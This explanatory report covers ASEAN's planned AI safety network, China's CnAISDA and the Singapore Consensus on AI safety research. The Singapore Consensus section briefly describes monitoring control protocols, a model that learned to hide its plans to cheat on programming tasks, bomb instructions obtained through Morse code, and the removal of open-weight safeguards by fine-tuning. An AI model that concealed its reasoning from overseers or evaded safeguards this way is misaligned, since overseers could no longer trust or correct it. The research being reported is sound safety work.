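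Timor-Leste appears to have no AI testing institute or AI law. It joined ASEAN at the summit that created the network and still had to accede to many of the group's existing agreements. ASEAN's leaders encouraged further work to strengthen the country's institutions and encouraged outside partners to continue their support. Timor-Leste probably needs officials who can follow the network's discussions before it needs a laboratory.

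In February 2026 the ASEAN Foundation, which promotes ASEAN's work to the public, published a study of the region. It found that digital maturity and institutional capacity were uneven, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). The foundation also surveyed schools and universities. Nearly 90% of Vietnamese students said they used generative AI, but only about a quarter had received formal training in it. The foundation's director, Piti Srisangnam, said, "We are seeing AI use grow faster than our systems' ability to guide it."

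MyDIGITAL promised that the network would take account of these different stages so that every member could benefit. That will be difficult. A course on the statistics of repeated test runs would suit Singapore's staff but be too advanced for most of the others, and an introduction to chatbots would teach Singapore's staff nothing. If the network mainly serves beginners, it will depend on the goodwill of the few members that can teach them.

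Testing AI models in Southeast Asian languages would give Singapore a practical reason to take part. Malay was the only Southeast Asian language in the International Network's multilingual test, and the members dropped it from the later test of AI agents. They have not published a joint result on whether a model's safeguards hold in Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer, Burmese or Tagalog. ASEAN's members have the native speakers needed for such tests. Since the ASEAN network is voluntary, a few willing governments could start without waiting for the others.

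### The values in ASEAN's guides

MyDIGITAL expects three existing documents to guide the network's safety work. These documents are the closest ASEAN has come to a shared definition of responsible AI.

The digital ministers adopted the first, the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, in early 2024. They recorded it in ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024) among the regional guidelines that should strengthen trust in digital services. It has seven principles:

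- transparency and explainability
- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
- robustness and reliability

Most of these appear in AI principles all over the world. The Guide is more specific about how a company should apply them. For instance, a company should decide how much human control a system needs by asking how likely and how serious any harm would be. A shop can let software recommend shoes on its own, but a hospital should have a doctor make the final diagnosis. For risks in between, a person can supervise the system and step in when something goes wrong.

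The Guide covers less than most AI safety institutes do. It is for organisations that use "traditional AI technologies" commercially, and it leaves out military and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military purposes), according to VOV World, Vietnam's state broadcaster. These exclusions largely cover tests of whether a model can help make a nerve agent or carry out a cyberattack.

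The ministers approved the other two documents in January 2025. The expanded guide on generative AI covers systems that write text or make images. It warns of false answers, deepfakes and fraud, loss of privacy, copyright infringement, bias, and people trusting a chatbot too much because it sounds human. It also recommends incident reporting and independent testing, which an active regional network could organise.

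The Responsible AI Roadmap is for governments and runs from 2025 to 2030. Kao described it and the expanded guide as practical tools for implementing responsible AI, and said in Shanghai that ASEAN AI Safe would pave the way for carrying out the Roadmap.

These documents give the region a common vocabulary, so a Thai bank and an Indonesian ministry can both say that a system needs a human in control and mean roughly the same thing. Kao calls the 2024 Guide a "baseline standard", which overstates its legal force, since a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

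ASEAN has also gone further in speeches than in its guides. In Shanghai, Kao said there was a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". None of the seven principles deals with AI that surpasses humans, and it is hard to see how a guide for companies could. A network that acted on this statement would need expertise in the most advanced models, which ASEAN as a group does not have.

### Common rules or national ones

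The members agree more readily on principles than on common rules. The Guide aims to make national frameworks interoperable, so that a company that satisfies one country's rules does not have to start again in the next, but it does not ask countries to adopt the same rules. *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, called the Guide "relatively business-friendly" and noted that the ministers had avoided contentious questions of data sovereignty, such as whether a country may keep its citizens' data within its borders.

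Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026) reported that Southeast Asia's banking associations agreed in November 2026 to develop a common baseline for governing AI, because differences between national rules could make it harder for banks to use AI across borders. For example, a bank might use one system to approve loans in three countries. If the first country requires a person to review every refusal, the second requires a written explanation and the third has no rule, the bank must build three versions or meet both requirements everywhere.

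The banks want their plan to match the work of the Working Group on AI Governance. The Daily Tribune's report does not mention ASEAN AI Safe. The omission fits the network's subordinate position, but it also suggests that companies looking for common rules do not yet look to the network for them.

ASEAN governments have reasons to keep deciding AI policy for themselves. Vietnam has just written an AI law and would not want a regional text to contradict it. Singapore relies more on voluntary frameworks. Timor-Leste might sensibly wait to see which approach works. The leaders' declaration on small businesses, adopted in Manila, makes the usual compromise. It encourages voluntary governance frameworks consistent with each country's laws and recommends that countries adopt recognised international standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME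 Digital Growth*.

Every member can sign on to voluntary rules, but such rules do little to solve the cross-border problem. A bank cannot rely on a voluntary framework if one of its regulators chooses not to use it. Binding rules would fix this, but members would probably agree only on weak ones because any member could block a strong one. For the next few years, shared test methods may be a better goal than shared law. Two countries can accept the same test report on a loan system even if they set different limits on its error rate.

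### "AI sovereignty"

No ASEAN country makes the world's most advanced AI models, so ASEAN governments have to decide how far to depend on foreign models. Many of them discuss this as *AI sovereignty*, a term they use in different ways.

At a meeting with Japan in Hanoi in January 2026, many ASEAN digital ministers said they wanted AI that reflects their own languages and cultures and does not rely too heavily on foreign systems, according to Yoshimasa Hayashi, the Japanese minister who co-chaired the meeting. The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative* (2026), which reports his account, adds that a language model carries the values of the country that made it, and that its users may not notice when it influences them.

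In June, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said it would be unrealistic for most countries to try to own every layer of AI, from chips to applications. She said they should instead make sure that they can govern AI effectively and choose their own technology partners, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026).

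The disagreement is smaller in practice than in speeches. Singapore has built an open model, SEA-LION, which is trained on Southeast Asian languages and has been downloaded more than 200,000 times. Malaysia has a model called ILMU, which VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development* mentions alongside SEA-LION. Both governments want models that work in local languages, and neither could replace every foreign system its companies use.

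Teo's version offers more to a small country, but only if the country can check what it buys. A government that cannot test a foreign chatbot in its own language has to trust the seller's claim that it is safe when choosing a partner. Some ability to test is therefore part of sovereignty, and it costs far less than a national model. Regional testing could give this ability to members that cannot afford it alone, if they are willing to rely on a neighbour's results. A government worried about dependence may see relying on Singapore as only a partial improvement on relying on California or Hangzhou.

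### Growth and caution

ASEAN's governments mostly approach AI as a source of growth. Kao said in Shanghai that AI could raise the region's output by up to 18%. The leaders welcomed a Philippine proposal for an AI hub for small businesses at their May 2026 summit, according to GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026). The November declaration called for affordable tools, better connections and training. Teo has said that wider adoption will be a major priority when Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027.

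In the November declaration, the leaders also asked for human oversight, cybersecurity, protection of personal data and programmes that teach business owners to assess the risks of AI. These are sensible precautions for a restaurant that lets a chatbot take bookings or a workshop that uses AI to write invoices. Small businesses like these are more likely to lose money to a wrong invoice or a leaked customer list than to a rogue AI system.

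The network struggles to get attention and money. As ASEAN chair, the Philippines centred its AI work on small businesses, and Singapore intends to build on that. Malaysia remains responsible for the network but no longer sets the summit agenda. In the Shanghai speech in which he promised growth, Kao also warned that the longer AI develops without universal rules, "the harder it becomes to steer". ASEAN's own rules remain voluntary, and the body that should help members apply them is behind schedule.

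Singapore could still use its year as chair to move the network forward. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chose deeper integration and wider partnerships as his theme, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). Teo has promised to invest in shared language models and governance toolkits for the region. Such toolkits are close to what ASEAN AI Safe would need, and Singapore is well placed to pass on what it learns in the International Network.

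### Offers from outside the region

Foreign governments have made offers faster than ASEAN has set up a body that could receive them. The declaration allows for outside partners, and MyDIGITAL expects them to help with training, research and knowledge sharing.

Japan has made the most detailed offers. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed a joint AI initiative on the day the ASEAN leaders adopted their declaration. Hayashi and the ASEAN digital ministers worked out the details in January 2026, agreeing to cooperate on language models, data centres, security, training, and legal frameworks against misuse such as disinformation. As a first step, Japan and Cambodia agreed to work on a model for Khmer, Cambodia's official language. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the ministers also committed to AI systems with "meaningful human oversight,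 accountability and responsibility".

AI safety became a separate subject in November, when Takaichi used the ASEAN–Japan summit in Manila to highlight the launch of a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership. The partnership is meant to address risks from rapid AI development, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). Japan could be a useful teacher because its own institute started mainly as a coordinating office, which is closer to what Malaysia plans than a laboratory is.

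Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in Manila on 16 November that China had agreed to closer cooperation on AI, including technology transfer and more training for Malaysia and other ASEAN countries, according to Sada El-Balad's *رئيس وزراء ماليزيا*. China also wants to influence the rules for AI. Governments signed the founding agreement of WAICO, the AI organisation that China proposed, in the same month that Kao spoke in Shanghai. Kao called ASEAN and China "well-placed to lead by example" and wanted closer coordination on standards, training, and norms for safety and cross-border data.

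Anwar added that AI and cybersecurity had come up in all of ASEAN's discussions with its partners, including Australia and South Korea, and that the governments had stressed the need for more cooperation. Both countries have institutes in the International Network and could offer ASEAN the methods they developed there, such as the Korean and Singaporean tests of whether an office agent leaks private data.

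Accepting help from many countries suits ASEAN, which tries to avoid choosing between the great powers, but it could make a common approach to safety harder. If Japan trains Cambodian officials to assess models, China trains Laotian officials and Singapore works with Britain, the region may end up with three ways of testing the same chatbot. The secretariat could ask donors to teach compatible methods and to record how they test once it opens. Until then, each member has to arrange this for itself, and the members with the fewest experts are least able to tell a foreign partner what they need.

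## The China AI Safety and Development Association

China makes many of the world's open-weight models, but it has never belonged to the International Network. It had no official body that could have joined until February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, when a group of Chinese institutions presented CnAISDA as the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. Foreign experts have since argued about whether CnAISDA is meant to represent China, change Chinese policy, or both.

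### Why China had no institute before 2025

China began regulating AI early, but mostly to address dangers other than catastrophic risks. Between 2021 and 2023 the government wrote rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The generative AI rules require companies that offer chatbots to assess them, mainly to keep them from producing politically sensitive content. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment based on dozens of interviews, found that some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. Officials were slower to take up the subject.

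The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit of 2023, which gave Chinese scientists a model to copy. China sent a vice minister and a group of academics to the summit. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of an institute of their own. A month later the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of creating an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". They did not specify which risks it should cover, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations.

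Several groups then competed for the role. One started in Shanghai in July 2024 and another, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, in September. New websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The Beijing institute's director, Zeng Yi, showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Elmgren and Guest still treated that question as open when the International Network first met in San Francisco that November.

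DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, reports three explanations that observers offered privately. Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, the Network's organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared founding an institute that would not be invited to join the Network. The first explanation best fits the contest between Beijing and Shanghai and the government's eventual support for a coalition, which spared it from choosing between the two cities.

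### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA's website appeared shortly before the Paris summit, only in English and with several broken links. The official list of side events described the group as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Its launch event took place on 11 February 2025, the summit's second day.

Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and advises China's cabinet, chaired the event. Xue said CnAISDA would represent China in talks and joint work with institutes around the world, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Much of the programme was about using AI. An official from an industry-ministry laboratory described its benefits in farming, commerce and hospitals. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns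 on AI risk, argued instead that powerful systems should have to pass safety evaluations before deployment.

The group also presented a document with six proposals, which is the clearest public record of what it wants from other countries:

- a global framework with the UN as the central platform and AI safety institutes sharing good practice
- joint action against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals
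- scientific agreement on risks and red lines, with early warning of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe
- more sharing of information among researchers, companies and governments
- international research on safety technology, with expert panels to identify and assess risks
- help for developing countries, including shared platforms for testing

The English and Chinese versions differ on the third point. In the English version, the group wants to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, which Singer and colleagues reproduced, the group calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The difference may only be due to loose translation, but a government that agrees to a threshold has to define in advance what would trigger a warning, while one that agrees to give warnings can decide case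 by case.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, argued for the new body in the *South China Morning Post*. She doubted that scientific cooperation could escape geopolitical tension but wanted the leading AI powers to make room for work on catastrophic risks. She also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report on AI safety and has warned that publishing ever more powerful models could lead to disaster. Fu conceded that open-source models are easier to misuse but argued that openness lets more people find their faults.

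Her argument holds for faults that a developer can correct in the next version, but not for a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. CnAISDA's own document calls for the world to be able to curb the spread of such models.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, leaves out "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

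Singer and colleagues suggested that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home, where official texts require equal attention to both. They also thought "association" might prevent confusion with the International Network. Both explanations are plausible, but the organisers used the names too inconsistently to show that the choices were deliberate. I-AIIG used both word orders in its English report on the Paris event, and Fu wrote "Network" in her article.

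The word for "safety" in the association's name, *anquan* (安全), also means "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and Xi Jinping often speaks of balancing it with development. Chinese officials can therefore use the same word when they ask whether a chatbot produces content that the state forbids, whether thieves can steal its data, or whether it helps someone make a nerve agent.

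The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translators have to decide how to put it into English each time. For example, the Chinese title of a company pledge that CnAISDA's members launched in July 2025 contains *anquan* once, and the English title has "Security and Safety". Britain's change from an AI Safety Institute to an AI Security Institute caused an argument there, but the change can be invisible in Chinese because a translator can use *anquan* in both names.

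A combined *anquan* score can mislead institutes that compare results. Suppose a test has 60 questions on forbidden political content and 40 on weapons. A model that passes all 60 political questions and 35 weapons questions scores 95%, although it failed one weapons question in eight. A foreign institute that read the score as "95% safe" would be badly misled. Reporting each evaluation separately, as the International Network advises, would solve the problem if both sides also agreed on the categories.

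Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu leads, and the American think tank Brookings have each published three reports on AI terminology as part of a dialogue that began in 2019, according to the Tsinghua center's 2026 report on US-China AI relations.

The Chinese meaning of "AI safety" may be widening. In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi spoke of AI "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She was not sure that Xi meant the same thing by the phrase as Western researchers do. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

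*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains differing impressions from two American visitors to the same conference. Alvin Graylin found that his contacts close to the regulators still understood safety as security and control of information, and that the company laboratories gave little priority to loss of control. Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" and called Xi's remarks groundbreaking. Both may be right, because Triolo was mostly describing speeches and the work of research institutes, while Graylin was describing regulators and companies. If so, the new meaning of safety has reached the people who attend international meetings sooner than the people who approve products.

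### The eight members

CnAISDA's members existed before it and kept their own work.

| Member | What it is | Relevant work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tsinghua University | Leading science university in Beijing | Policy research, safety benchmarks and international dialogues; CnAISDA's address and telephone number are here |
| Peking University | University in Beijing | No separate role in CnAISDA is publicly known |
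| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Zeng Yi's research on AI ethics, governance and safety |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank in the industry ministry | Tests models and coordinates the safety pledges of Chinese companies |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Body under the same ministry | Research and support for industry groups, with little earlier work on AI |
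| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed laboratory | Develops models and hosts an annual conference with sessions on AI safety |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Trains its own models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Organised the Paris launch together with I-AIIG |

CAICT's tests mix the two meanings of *anquan*. Its Fangsheng platform checks answers for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality", according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. It also appears to check whether a model asks for rights of its own, which some researchers connect with losing control of AI.

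CCID is the one unusual member. Singer and colleagues thought it might provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or represent development interests among members who care more about safety.

The association has not announced a director. Its website first named ten experts without giving them roles. Fu, who was not among them, became the best-known spokesperson. The others who speak most often are Xue and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Yao has been unusually blunt about the danger, telling a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

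The government's role is only partly clear. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng became the first official to confirm this in public, according to the *Special Edition* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Huo runs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. He did not explain whether support meant money, instructions or simply permission.

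### A network without its own staff

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA. They reported the same a few months later in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a shorter AI Frontiers article based on their study. The British institute, by contrast, started with its own testers and about £50 million a year.

A network of existing organisations like CnAISDA is cheap and can start at once with people who already know the subject. Canada and France, both in the International Network, also built their institutes from existing organisations. CnAISDA's form is therefore a poor reason to exclude China from the International Network.

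The drawback is that CnAISDA has no staff of its own to assign to a task. If Singapore's institute wanted to repeat its tests of office agents with a Chinese partner, CnAISDA could introduce it to Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the laboratory would have to supply the engineers and computers, and it could refuse.

Triolo considered Shanghai AI Laboratory the closest thing China has to a technical evaluation institute, because people who train large models learn how to examine them. It also has a conflict of interest, because it develops models, runs commercial operations and might have to judge its competitors. Triolo saw little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The British institute has no right to demand access either, but it doesn't sell models.

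In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing severe risks and applied it to 18 leading models. Using Inspect, the British institute's free software, they tested for early signs of seven dangers, including deception, self-copying, and help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that the risks and methods had come to closely resemble those in the US and UK. British and Chinese testers can therefore understand each other's work without any agreement between their governments.

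### Shanghai in 2025 and 2026

CnAISDA's first big appearance in China was at the World AI Conference in July 2025, where it organised a three-hour session on development and safety. No main session of the conference had focused on safety before. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia thought the warning important because CAICT tests models, drafts standards and advises the government.

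CnAISDA's members used the session to launch a pledge for companies, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. CAICT led the drafting, which built on a pledge that 17 companies had signed in December 2024. Signatories promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, have specialists probe models for weaknesses by attacking them before release, protect data and infrastructure, and tell the public about a model's limits. The 2025 version added international cooperation and broadened the promise on advanced risks to cover misuse in "high-risk scenarios" (full text in Secrss, 2025).

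According to the Carnegie study, the 2024 pledge closely resembled the one that AI developers made at the Seoul summit. It is weaker in one important way, because it has no promise to hold a model back. In Seoul, the companies promised to define risks they would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded them. The Chinese companies promise to set "realistic" baselines for risk. If a signatory's testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company could publish a warning, release the model and argue that it had kept its word.

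Concordia counted five new signatories, for a total of 22. The new signatories were phone makers, cybersecurity firms and a telecoms company rather than leading model developers. Concordia added them to the original 17, which included DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The companies' practices remain hard to check because CAICT published 43 short descriptions of common practices, with little detail about any single firm.

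At the next global summit, in India in February 2026, China had a smaller delegation and made fewer announcements than in Paris, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which suggested that the Chinese New Year holiday might explain this. I-AIIG (2026) reported that its staff attended working groups and side events under the institute's own name.

On 18 July 2026, during the World AI Conference, CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting on tests and standards for advanced AI and on protecting critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and conference delegates from the UK, the US, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). It is unclear whether any of them worked for a foreign AI safety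 institute.

Yao named three kinds of risk there: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the loss of mental abilities that people leave to machines. He presented his team's work on automated evaluation and argued that trust requires open methods and tests that others can repeat. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is. The participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards. The organisers published a summary but no joint text.

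A small private meeting can be more useful than a large session because foreign officials speak more freely in private, but it gives the public little to judge. *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (I-AIIG, 2026) reported that I-AIIG ran its own forum on AI governance the same day, with more than 300 participants, so Tsinghua evidently does not need CnAISDA to reach an international audience.

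### Speaking for China or steering it

Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. It launched at a foreign summit, had an English-only website, and imposed no requirements on Chinese developers. They thought the party supported it largely because China wanted a part in global discussions.

They thought its founders also wanted more influence with Chinese leaders. Xue, Yao and others had warned of catastrophic risks for years, and an official platform gave their warnings more weight. There were signs that the leaders were listening. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

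These two aims support each other. Experts who know what the British and American institutes are testing are more useful to Chinese officials, and foreign institutes have more reason to talk to experts whom those officials consult. It is harder to show that CnAISDA has changed anything. In June 2025, Carnegie researchers said the Shanghai conference the next month would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. By the autumn they had seen a well-attended session and a slightly longer pledge, and judged that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action on global-scale risks.

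Chinese policy has developed further since then. Besides Xi's speech, the newsletter AI Safety in China covered a new national safety framework in September 2026 and a new safety department at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in October. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

Nothing published shows that CnAISDA caused this change, though its experts may have supplied ideas and vocabulary. There are simpler explanations. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones. Chinese leaders who thought of dangerous models as a distant foreign problem now have to consider their own, and they want foreign customers to trust Chinese products.

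CnAISDA is one of several Chinese organisations involved in AI safety and governance. Four government bodies have shaped China's AI rules, and a separate national committee writes the technical standards. CAICT runs its own safety assessments and invited companies to register for the first round of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Zeng directs a Beijing institute that is not a member of CnAISDA, but his other employer is a member, and CnAISDA lists him among its experts. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led international organisation, reported that in March 2026 Zeng chaired a meeting of more than 50 experts from several countries who were planning a report on the risks of advanced AI.

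Triolo thought foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He described a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the testing tools and Beijing decides which risks to test for and why. Things may turn out that way, and China has organised its semiconductor work similarly. For now, foreign institutes have several possible partners, none of which can promise that the others, or the ministries, will act on a shared finding.

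### China and the International Network

China had no institute for the Network to invite before CnAISDA launched in February 2025, though experts from Chinese institutions joined some of the meetings in San Francisco. DigiChina thought that CnAISDA might make Chinese membership possible, but expected opposition to continue. Neither the Network nor CnAISDA is known to have announced an invitation or a request to join.

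The American objections are the most serious. US policymakers worry that technical work with Chinese experts could accidentally improve China's military abilities. For example, a shared test of whether a model can find security holes also helps its users make a model better at finding them. In March 2025 the US put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. The list does not forbid conversation, but cautious officials may avoid discussing AI methods because it is unclear when a discussion becomes a transfer of technology.

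Members also have less need of a Chinese partner because they can download open-weight Chinese models and test them without asking anyone, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. But this doesn't give them information about unreleased models or about accidents inside Chinese companies.

Chinese officials have long preferred to deal with AI at the UN, where every country has a seat. CnAISDA's Paris document keeps the UN at the centre but gives the institutes an active role, so its founders object to being left out of cooperation among institutes, not to the cooperation itself. In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies declared their opposition to "exclusive 'small circles'" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. A few weeks earlier, a leading AI conference had barred some Chinese scholars from submitting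 papers, citing an American sanctions list, and several Chinese groups had called for a boycott.

The complaint is less convincing because China's own new organisation, WAICO, has no major Western democracy among its 29 founding signatories.

Limited technical contact remains possible and has already happened. The British institute reached out to Chinese organisations before CnAISDA existed, and Singapore worked with BAAI on attacking models to find weaknesses. Graylin heard wide support in Shanghai for common tests and an international standard for safety evaluation. Some participants argued that countries could recognise each other's test results while keeping different laws. Graylin thought the Chinese side would respond better to proposals about criminals and terrorists misusing AI for cyberattacks or weapons than to proposals about AI escaping human control.

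That advice conflicts with the American worry, because governments are least willing to share tests on weapons and hacking. Testing ordinary safeguards in Mandarin would be easier to start with. The Network's multilingual test covered Mandarin, but no Chinese institution took part. Chinese graders could help find out why the test's LLM judge and human graders often disagreed. They and the Network's members would first have to decide which answers count as harmful, and leave political content out of the score.

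## Research priorities agreed by Chinese and Western scientists

No Chinese institution takes part in the International Network's joint tests, but Chinese scientists have agreed with Western colleagues on what AI safety researchers should study. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result. The International AI Safety Report and the International Dialogues on AI Safety have also brought Chinese and Western scientists together.

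### The Singapore meeting

A committee of eight scientists prepared the first draft. Three worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua, two at the Canadian AI institute Mila and one in Singapore. They drew on the first International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from the British institute, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. The participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft several times, aiming to keep the points most researchers agreed on.

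The contributors included staff from six institutes in the International Network (the British, Japanese, South Korean, Singaporean and French ones and the EU's AI Office) and researchers from four of CnAISDA's eight members. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also took part. The list includes nobody from the American institute or from a large Chinese AI company. One contributor worked for BAAI, which the US had put on its Entity List a month earlier.

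Contributors to the Singapore Consensus made no commitments by taking part. They spoke for themselves, and their views were not necessarily those of their employers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes *coordination*, where parties acknowledge shared views and pursue common goals separately, from *collaboration*, where they work jointly. By these definitions, the Singapore Consensus is coordination and the International Network's joint tests are collaboration.

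### Three groups of problems

The Singapore Consensus sorts the research into three groups: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It calls for several layers of defence, so that one layer might catch what another has missed.

One problem in the first group is that testers cannot yet show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Researchers discovered only after one model's release that it consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. An institute can test requests in ten languages and still miss a code that nobody thought of. The contributors therefore want efficient ways to infer whether a model has rare or hidden abilities.

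The second group includes protecting open-weight models. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads it can train it further. A few dozen small training steps on harmful examples are often enough to remove the safeguards. One idea on the list is to teach models harmless but false information about dangerous topics, so that a user who removes the refusals gets instructions that don't work.

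The third group deals with systems that are more capable than the people or programs overseeing them. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers and understands them better than the staff do. A weaker but trusted model could check each action before the agent takes it, or two strong models could argue for and against the action in front of a weaker judge. Song and colleagues warned that such methods might not work for systems far beyond human ability. Systems can also fool their overseers. When one developer trained a model not to plan ways of cheating on programming tasks, the model learned to hide its plans.

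The agreed priorities don't include research on AI policy. They cover how to measure whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, but not which government should act when it has.

### Research that rivals can share

Song and colleagues argued that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest", meaning developers would gain by sharing it even with competitors. They compared developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash harms the whole industry.

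The idea comes from Bucknall and co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a member of the Singapore committee. They named four risks that a government runs when its researchers work with a rival's. The table applies these risks to two invented projects: a written threshold beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a joint test of how well models can hack.

| Risk | Written threshold | Joint hacking test |
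| --- | --- | --- |
| AI becomes more capable everywhere | Unlikely, since the experts write down what they already know | Possible, since methods that bring out a model's hacking skill can also help to improve it |
| The rival catches up | Unlikely, for the same reason | Likely if one side is better at elicitation |
| Secrets leak | Unlikely if the text describes outcomes and leaves out methods | Likely, since a realistic test may draw on knowledge of a country's own networks |
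| A partner does deliberate harm | Each side may steer the wording to suit its own companies | A partner could hide a backdoor in the shared software |

Bucknall and colleagues reached a similar result for whole fields. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and verification research than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

A shared threshold is less useful if governments have no common way to tell whether a model has crossed it. Song and colleagues offered a partial solution, in which a country that finds a dangerous ability in a model could warn the others without revealing the methods that brought it out. The others would then have to take its word. Verification research could help by finding ways to prove a claim about a model or a data centre without exposing everything else.

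Safety research can also bring commercial advantage. Bucknall and colleagues pointed out that training models on human feedback, a safety technique, made them perform better too. Governments therefore have to judge each project separately. An encouraging precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

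### The second edition

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2025) calls itself a "living document". The organisers held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

This time the contributors included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, Chinese companies that could use the research. Two people from CAICT, the Chinese ministry think tank that tests models, also contributed. The American institute is again not among the contributors.

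The main change is a fourth group of research, on *societal resilience*, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that are not prevented. The stated reasons were that incidents had grown and that open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. For example, if someone can soon download a model that helps design a virus, it makes sense to work on screening laboratories' orders for synthetic DNA.

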